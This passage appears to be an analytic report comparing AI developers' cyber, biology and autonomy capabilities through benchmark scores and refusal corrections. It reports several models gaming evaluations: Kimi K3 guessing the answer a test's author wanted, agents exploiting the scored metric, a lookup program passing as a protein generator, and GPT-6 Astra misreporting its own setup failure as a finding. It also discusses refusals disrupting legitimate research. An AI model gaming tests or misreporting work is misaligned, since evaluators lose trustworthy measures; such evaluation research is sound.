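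Converting scores into months adds another problem. The four-month lag on the ECI corresponded to a gap of eight points, according to Epoch AI. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, the best models need almost seven months to gain eight points:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The four-month and seven-month figures differ because new models arrive at irregular intervals and some bring large jumps in capability, so both can describe the same general gap. Seven months would match Epoch AI's cyber figure.

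The estimates also cover models from different dates. Epoch AI's October figure is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had sharply raised the best cyber scores. AISI's figure of four to seven months is for models that Z.ai and DeepSeek released by June, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the spring jumps. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an earlier Lyptus Research study that found a cyber lag of 5.7 months.

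The Cyber-ECI combines many tests, so it is probably a better guide to the lag in cybersecurity than Z.ai's own CyberGym result for GLM-5.3, which suggests almost no lag. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but CyberGym was already close to saturated in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was behind both American models.

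A model that lags by six months can still be harmful. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### Possible reasons for K3's weak cyber scores

K3 may have needed more tokens than the testers allowed. The runs on The Last Ones stopped at 100 million tokens. LatchBio found that K3 used about four times as many tokens in runs where it reasoned about how its answer would be graded. If it did the same in cyber tests, it would have reached the token limit early. When Lyptus Research raised the token limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million, the length of cyber task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

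But higher token limits help American models too. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before. AISI thinks its set-up underestimates open-weight models only slightly. A token limit also probably doesn't explain why K3 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, which normally limits the number of messages instead.

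Unreliability over long tasks is a better explanation, at least for the simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, but solved nothing on FrontierCyber, which uses real products. Irregular concluded that K3 was limited less by its basic security knowledge than by its ability to keep a long operation on course and turn partial progress into a finished attack. GLM-5.2 similarly stalled on The Last Ones after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning.

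Alternatively, K3's coding scores may have been too high, rather than its cyber scores too low. LatchBio searched 2,544 of K3's runs for phrases about graders, reference solutions or how the test was made, and found them in about 61%. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–14% for the GPT-5.6 models. K3 used such phrases even when LatchBio had removed every mention of an evaluation from the task. In some runs it guessed which answer the test's author wanted and then looked for a method that produced it.

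A model that learned such habits in training could do very well on familiar coding benchmarks and less well on unfamiliar work. If so, K3's general capability was closer to Opus 4.6's, and its biology and cybersecurity results were roughly as expected. LatchBio did not test this explanation on coding, and it suspects that other models also notice evaluations but show it less openly. Still, the explanation fits all three of K3's results and the longer lags on private benchmarks.

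### The distillation hypothesis

The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, could explain why K3 was good at coding and poor at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn from many examples of good coding and very few exploits. The joint assessment did not propose or test this explanation.

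If the hypothesis is right, K3 should also be weak in biology, because Fable has strong safeguards there too. K3 was weaker in biology than in coding, but most of LatchBio's tasks are ordinary research, and Anthropic may not block many of them.

The release dates suggest that Fable 5 wasn't the main cause. It launched only 37 days before K3, so Moonshot could have used its public outputs only in the last stage of training. K2 Thinking, which had some of the same weaknesses, came out seven months before Fable 5. Moonshot might have distilled older Claude models, but The Decoder offers no evidence of that. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* rejects distillation as the general explanation for how Chinese companies keep up, but the article is about Z.ai's model and doesn't show what Moonshot did.

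Distillation may have contributed to K3's profile, but Kratsios's accusation and a plausible mechanism are weak grounds for believing that it did.

### Cyber training and Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3 may also have had less practice at security tasks than its American rivals. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides some evidence of this. Announced on 23 October, it is K3 with much more post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises.

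Moonshot therefore removed security data from both before releasing the weights, but kept general coding tasks. It compared the released version with an unrestricted version, trained with the security data, on a private test of building exploits for recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. With three attempts per task, the unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

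Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but most of the skill remained. The remaining skill may have come from ordinary coding practice, as Opus 5's exploit skills seem to have, or from K3's original pretraining, which Moonshot did not redo. Moonshot's comparison is more direct evidence than Opus 5's scores of how leaving out security data affects a large model, but outsiders can't repeat it because the test is private.

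According to Maier, even the released version is much better at exploits than K3. The same base model could therefore learn to build exploits with further training, most of it not about security. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai similarly used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training. K3's weakness in July was probably due more to limited post-training than to a lack of security data.

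K3.1 Pro is closer to the best closed models in general work than in cybersecurity. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, compared with 58.2% for Astra and 66.4% for Opus 5.5, which was then a month old. In cybersecurity, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Some of this difference is deliberate, because Moonshot held back the model's exploit skills but not its coding.

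## Biology: SecureBio's tests and their changing leaders

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, runs biology tests on models from nine companies. It uses the same settings for every model, so its scores are better for comparing developers than the scores companies publish themselves. The leading developers have been closer in biology than in cybersecurity. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google have each held the record on SecureBio's best-known test, usually by a few percentage points.

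### What SecureBio measures

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions. Each describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model must pick every true statement and no false one. SecureBio explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it wanted to capture what scientists learn from lab meetings and hallway conversations instead of textbooks. The 36 virologists it recruited averaged 22.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

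Three other tests also consist of questions. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods in molecular biology. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on the pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse. World Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

The remaining tests, which give the model a computer and a task, are closer to real work than the question sets. ABC-Bench combines biology with programming, ABLE follows the stages of a protein-design project, and ReproBAIT requires the model to rebuild published biology software. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) points out that VCT covers only a single exchange with the model.

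### GPT-5.5 in April 2026

In early April, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The right-hand column lists the models that did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

| | GPT-5.5 | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 52.0% | none |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
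| Human pathogens | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%; GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), which each refused about 16% |

GPT-5.5 led outright only on VCT, where it refused no questions. It was also the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who took that test.

Gemini's result is good evidence that a model can lead another in biology while trailing it in cybersecurity. Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had about the same coding score, and GPT-5.4 built more than four times as many exploits on ExploitGym. Yet only Gemini outscored every virologist on VCT. Image skills may explain part of its lead, because some VCT questions include images and Gemini models have tended to do well on image tests. That part of the lead would have little to do with virology.

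On World Class Bio, GPT-5.5 beat every model from other companies and trailed only three older OpenAI models. Rare biological knowledge therefore looks like a lasting strength of OpenAI's models.

GPT-5.5 did not set a record on ABC-Bench, where the top scores were already close to the maximum. SecureBio reports in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed one of the three tasks perfectly in every run, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same on another. All the models it tested beat the median human expert. On ABLE, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little more than that the model was roughly level with other leading models.

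### The record since April

The first two scores below come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public table of results. The others are SecureBio's.

| Date | Highest VCT score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | OpenAI's o3 |
| November 2025 | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | 52.0% | GPT-5.5 |
| June 2026 | about 54% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 2026 | 57.8% | GPT-6 Astra |

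Each new record was two to four points above the last. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score with a margin of only 0.3 points, but that seems to describe repeated runs on the same questions. A different set of virology questions could shift the score much further. If the 322 questions are a random sample of those a virologist might ask, the standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. The models all answer the same questions, which makes the difference between two models more certain than either score alone. Even so, a lead of two points is thin evidence that one model is better at virology.

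Anthropic's models may be as good as OpenAI's. Opus 5 scored 59% in July on a virology test that was apparently a version of VCT. If the scores are comparable, that is slightly higher than the result that SecureBio called its highest in September.

The rankings on rare knowledge moved differently. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, compared with the 53.2% SecureBio measured in April. Late changes to the model or the set-up seem to have raised its score by about six points, more than most of the gaps between companies. At 59%, GPT-5.5 would have trailed only GPT-5.2 Pro.

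GPT-6 Astra then fell back to 61.6% on World Class Bio, about six questions out of 96 below Sol. On the human pathogen test the two models were almost level, at 65.9% for Astra and 66.5% for Sol. Astra is newer and generally stronger than Sol, which comes from the same company, but it showed no measurable gain in knowledge in either area.

Results for xAI's Grok come from a different tester, LatchBio. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on LatchBio's test of pathogen surveillance, the analysis of genetic data that public-health laboratories use to follow outbreaks. Opus 5 scored higher and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower, although Sol had beaten every earlier model on three of SecureBio's four tests of biology knowledge.

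### How refusals change the ranking

Opus 4's high score comes from the few questions it didn't refuse. It probably didn't contain more knowledge about dangerous pathogens than GPT-5.5, since it dates from May 2025, almost a year earlier.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B refuses 40 and gets 42 of the other 60 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
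|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted as wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 60% | 42 / 60 = 70% |

Model A leads by 18 points on one method and trails by ten on the other. The true order depends on how Model B would have done on the 40 questions it refused. It would need to get 18 of them right to tie with Model A. If it got 20 right, its full score would be 62%, and if it got only ten right, 52%.

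The corrected score is accurate only if the refused questions are as hard as the rest. Otherwise it suffers from selection bias, because the model's refusals determine which questions count. Questions that look hazardous may be harder than average, since they often concern rare procedures, and this would make the corrected score too high. But the model may also refuse easy questions merely because they name a notorious virus, which would make the score too low.

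The possible error grows with the refusal rate. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share s of the others right, its full score must lie between

(1 − r) × s and (1 − r) × s + r

For Model B the range is 42% to 82%. A model that refused 90% of a test and got 70% of the rest right could have a full score anywhere from 7% to 97%. Opus 4's higher score than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen test is therefore almost no evidence that it is more capable. Its successor, Opus 4.1, scored only 43% on VCT, nine points below GPT-5.5, which also makes it unlikely that Opus 4 has a real lead.

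Refusals aren't a reliable sign of hazard either. LatchBio mixed routine biology tasks with hazardous ones disguised as ordinary research. Grok 4.6 completed 64.8% of the routine tasks and refused 59.2% of the hazardous ones, and xAI reports that no other model exceeded 50% on both. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio complains that refusals disrupt legitimate research. A tester who excludes refused questions may therefore exclude many harmless ones.

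GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every run of one ABLE task but still earned marks, because the "safer" alternative it offered met many of the original requirements. SecureBio's corrected score excludes those runs, so it omits some evidence of what the model can do.

SecureBio combines its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards. Anyone who subtracted general capability from this index to find a biology residual could mistake refusals by a cautious developer's models for limited knowledge of biology.

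Testers can avoid most of these problems by using a "helpful-only" version of a model, which is not trained to refuse requests. Only the developer can supply this version, and it can score differently from the ordinary one. On an OpenAI test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on how its refusals are scored. OpenAI tests practical know-how with 60 multiple-choice questions and uses an expert score of 80% as a guide. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%, which implies that Astra refused or evaded 16 questions. Excluding those questions gives 38/44, or 86%, which is also above the expert score.

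### Why a developer's VCT score differs from SecureBio's

Developers have not always used SecureBio's format. OpenAI asked o3 to choose a single correct answer, and a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. In SecureBio's format, four statements allow 16 combinations, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time. Ten statements allow 1,024 combinations.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how a test's format can affect the results. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, but SecureBio's harder format gave 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The easier version was probably saturated, and it hid this nine-point gap.

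The o3 report and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also used an early version of the question set. Google gave no human scores. Readers who looked up the experts' 22.1% and compared it with Gemini's result would have overestimated the model's advantage, because Gemini was tested in the easy format and the experts in the hard one.

OpenAI now uses SecureBio's format, but Astra still has three different scores.

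| | Astra's score on VCT |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, refusals counted as wrong | 55.8% |
| OpenAI, refusals counted as right | 63.1% |
| SecureBio, refusals left out | 57.8% |

OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out of OpenAI's own run would give

55.8 / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 60.2%

This is 2.4 points above SecureBio's figure, a larger difference than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals can't explain this remaining difference, but SecureBio tested a pre-release version and may have used different settings. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three company reports they examined fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, so readers often can't tell what caused such a difference.

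### Does biology need specialised training?

Biologists usually design proteins with software trained for that purpose. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could also design new proteins, by reasoning and writing code. This suggests that biology may not require its own training. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, said that about 11% of the designs bound.

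The result supports the view that general skill carries over into biology, but specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. A general model may therefore need less biology training because it can use tools that already contain the expertise. Many of these tools are free. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, notes that the University of Washington released the protein generator RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. Every developer's models can use it, which should narrow the differences between them.

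Building such a tool is harder. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could recreate one function of each of three published tools from a description. The agents had training data and 12 hours on one graphics chip, but no internet access. The table shows the average score over three attempts when agents were given the full scientific paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

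| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN (finds sequences for a protein shape) | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| RFdiffusion3 (generates protein shapes) | 22.8% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 18.2% |

All four models matched the molecule tool, so this easy task didn't distinguish between them. Opus 5 did best on ProteinMPNN, but a score above 100% doesn't mean it built a better tool, because the agents concentrated on the one measure that counted toward the score.

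None of the models clearly recreated RFdiffusion3. Sol's 99.6% came from a program that looked up known proteins instead of generating new ones. Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but its proteins lacked a basic structural element that almost all of the original tool's designs contained. The time limit may have made the task impossible, since the original training code also scored zero after 12 hours.

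Memory may explain some of the agents' success. In 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, the oldest of the three tools, an AI judge found signs that agents recalled details they had not been given. It found such signs in only 3 of 24 attempts at the closed-source tool, where the agents did equally well.

These results suggest that skill at coding and machine learning carries over into building biology tools. Kimi K3, for example, did slightly better than Sol on ProteinMPNN, although LatchBio had found that the model's ordinary biology skills were about five months behind the frontier. Kimi K3's ReproBAIT result is closer to its strong coding scores than to its biology results. An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, so keeping a tool's code secret may not protect it much if the company publishes the method.

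Astra's results fit the same pattern. OpenAI reports that Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of published performance on ReproBAIT, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. But Astra did worse than Sol on World Class Bio. General progress seems to help much more with biology done on a computer than with rare facts, which is consistent with the results of filtering biology texts out of training data.

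Companies have nevertheless begun making products for biologists. OpenAI's plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* refers to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life sciences model. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Science and said it would develop its own drugs. A product name doesn't show whether a company trained a new model or adapted an existing one. But companies that sell to drug developers have a reason to train models on biology, which could make the differences between AI companies larger than current scores show.

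### From test scores to real-world harm

A low score on a biology test is more informative than a high one. Ho and Berg (2025) argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that a model that fails such tests probably adds little risk, while one that passes may or may not. They consider VCT more relevant than the other common biology benchmarks because it targets unwritten practical knowledge. But no set of questions can test whether someone has the manual skill to do an experiment or can get the equipment without attracting attention.

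In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI similarly describes the need for physical access to laboratories and materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Ho and Berg add that many people already have such access. Physical barriers therefore protect more against a beginner at home than against a trained scientist.

Laboratory trials are the best way to settle how much AI helps, and so far they disagree. The 153-person trial with mid-2025 models found no significant benefit, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Trials can overstate what an attacker could do if they supply a working laboratory, which removes an obstacle a real attacker would face, and can understate it if they are short, since a determined attacker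 might spend months.

Long conversations also reveal strengths and weaknesses that question sets miss. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study not yet published. It also misread some papers and defended its mistakes until the scientists pointed them out. Experts would often notice such errors but beginners might not, so the model could be more useful to experts.

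In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio listed understanding how AI advances translate into actual risk as one of its aims for 2026. It also expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually rather than at a single clear threshold. A high VCT score is only indirect evidence of a dangerous skill, unlike a working exploit in cybersecurity, so a three-point lead on VCT need not mean that one company's model is more dangerous than another's.

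### Leads in biology and in cybersecurity

Cai observed in late 2025 that progress in biology lined up with progress in other domains. That is true over several years, but GPT-6 Astra's gains over its predecessor were very uneven. The first three results in the table are SecureBio's scores, corrected for refusals. Sandbox Bench is OpenAI's own test of attacks on software similar to what the company uses internally.

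| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | about 54% | 57.8% |
| Human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

OpenAI got the ExploitGym gain with far fewer output tokens. There was much less progress on its biology tests for the Critical threshold, in which models predict the results of laboratory experiments. On one of them, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. These scores left plenty of room to improve, so saturation can't explain the lack of progress. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the uneven gains are consistent with the ratings.

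Models may improve faster at exploits because these are easier to practise in training. Biological knowledge comes mostly from published papers, and every developer can train on much the same papers. That would also explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have such similar scores on VCT.

A small lead in biology scores can represent months of progress. The best VCT score rose by about 14 percentage points in the 17 months from o3 to Astra, or 0.8 points a month, so a two-point lead equals about two and a half months of progress. In cybersecurity, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was equivalent to three to four months of progress, yet Mythos Preview built 18 complete browser exploits and GPT-5.5 built none. A model from a developer a few months behind the leader may therefore be almost as good at virology but far worse at building exploits.

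## Autonomy: task length and real work across developers

Autonomy, unlike virology or hacking, can apply to work in any subject, so an autonomy score depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. The best-known scores mostly concern software and come from METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do without human help.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, a type of average that limits the influence of a few very slow attempts. METR then runs the model six times on each task, and people review any run that may have earned its score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to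 the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. In METR's original set of tasks β averaged roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that value, a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon would have these chances:

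| Length of task for a skilled human | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This model would fail one in seven 15-minute tasks and complete almost a quarter of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon. GPT-5 had similar horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that relays METR's figures.

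A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals also started without any background knowledge of the project, so an employee who already knew the code would often need less time.

Human completion times are a large source of uncertainty in time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that systematic errors in these times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Such errors would move every model's horizon in the same direction, so they matter less for ranking developers than for a rule that sets a limit in hours.

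Equal ratios between time horizons also don't represent equal progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take two. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

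### The trend to November 2026

In its first study, METR found that the longest task horizon of any AI model had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

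By then METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer three months behind the leader would have a horizon 56% as long as the leader's.

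### Horizons by developer

Models from mid-2025 offer the clearest comparison between developers because their horizons were well within the range of METR's tasks. The last column below shows the horizon expected from each model's ECI, with OpenAI's o3 as the reference. This estimate assumes that horizons doubled every four months while the ECI rose by 14 points a year, or one doubling for every 4.7 points.

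| Model and 2025 release | ECI | Time horizon | Expected from ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (August) | 150.0 | 137 minutes | 141 minutes |
| xAI's Grok 4 (July) | – | 110 minutes | – |
| OpenAI's o3 (April) | 147.1 | 92 minutes | reference |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May) | 143.4 | about 80 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | – | 39 minutes | – |

GPT-5's horizon was almost exactly what its general capability predicted. Opus 4's was about 50% longer than predicted, which fits the Claude component. This is the pattern of strength in long computer tasks that Epoch AI found in older benchmark scores. But the evidence is weak, because METR regards differences of up to a factor of two between its estimation methods as within its error bars, and the ECI values are uncertain too.

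The most surprising result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon, which was less than half of o3's even though Gemini was the newer model. *tdko's Shortform* called this worse than expected given how good the model otherwise was. The gap equals about five months of progress at the pace of the time. It may reflect weak programming skills more than weak autonomy, since nearly all of METR's tasks involve code.

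In 2026, time horizons became much less useful for comparing developers. Opus 4.6's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at the current doubling time. A rival model's horizon would have to be much longer or shorter for METR to tell the two apart. METR also doesn't measure every model, and as of May it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

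For later models, scores on software benchmarks are the nearest substitute. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the general and software versions of the ECI for September's two leading models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general version and 164 on the software version, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and 167. Anthropic's model was again better at software than its general score would suggest, and OpenAI's was slightly worse. However, the differences are only two or three points, and software benchmarks include many short tasks.

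### Other kinds of work

METR's 2025 comparison across domains used nine existing benchmarks. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed the usual value of β and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put models about two years behind their level in the other subjects. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

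METR could not estimate a time horizon for answering questions about videos, because a video's length had little relation to the difficulty of the questions. Models did almost as well on hour-long videos as on short clips. METR also expected benchmark tasks to be easier than real work, because tasks that take few resources to run and score are easy to train models on.

Computer use has since improved greatly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 70.6% in July, so the two companies were close on this test by September.

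Models' weakness at work that requires judgement is now clearer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they usually matched or beat the skilled people who took METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

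Training methods could explain the difference. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can reward success automatically. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks may be a poor predictor of how long a model can usefully work on a vague problem.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Graders use a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models in November.

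| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65% (Fable 5.1) | 82% (Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, so general capability does not predict the 17-point gap. Neither model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

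A score of 65% can hide serious mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit for the models it was testing that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Astra had completed much of the work, but its conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

OpenAI's product focus does not convincingly explain the gap. The company advertises Astra for office work, including updating customer records, analysing data and making plots, so it has plenty of reason to train for tasks like Epoch AI's. The two companies were also level in October. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the gap opened within a single round of releases, which suggests a recent change in Anthropic's training more than a lasting difference in what the companies sell.

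The choice of tasks probably matters more. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, chip design, biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Which of the two companies ranks higher therefore depends on the mix of tasks.

Anthropic's models outscored GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges considered Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was about two months older than Fable 5, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

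Grading could also explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's staff grade the work by hand against their own standards, and a model might gain many points on easy requirements while still failing the hard ones. Using AI graders instead would create a different problem, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Autonomy as part of cyber and biology scores

Because a cyber range requires persistence as well as knowledge of hacking, general training can raise a model's score there. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and a model knows how to do each one 99% of the time but avoids losing track of the plan at each step only 95% of the time. Its chance of finishing is

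(0.99 × 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 29%

If better general training raised the second figure to 98%, the chance would rise to 55%. The model's cyber score would almost double, even though it had learned nothing new about hacking. AISI can't always tell which of the two a model lacks, as with GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. In biology, better autonomy should raise scores more on long projects, such as the protein-design task that Opus 5 failed to finish, than on question sets such as VCT.

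METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so training a model heavily on hacking would lengthen its measured time horizon somewhat, even if the model became no better at other long work.

Persistence can't explain every difference between developers, though. Fable 5.1 was better than GPT-6 Astra at software engineering, which also rewards persistence, but scored 12 points lower on ExploitGym. Unless safeguards lowered Fable's score, Astra probably had some advantage specific to exploits.

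Comparing short and long tests within one domain would help separate persistence from subject knowledge. If a new model improves only on the long tests, better persistence is the more likely cause, and the same gain should appear in long tasks from other domains. If it also improves on the short tests, it has probably learned more about the subject.

### AI research as a threshold of its own

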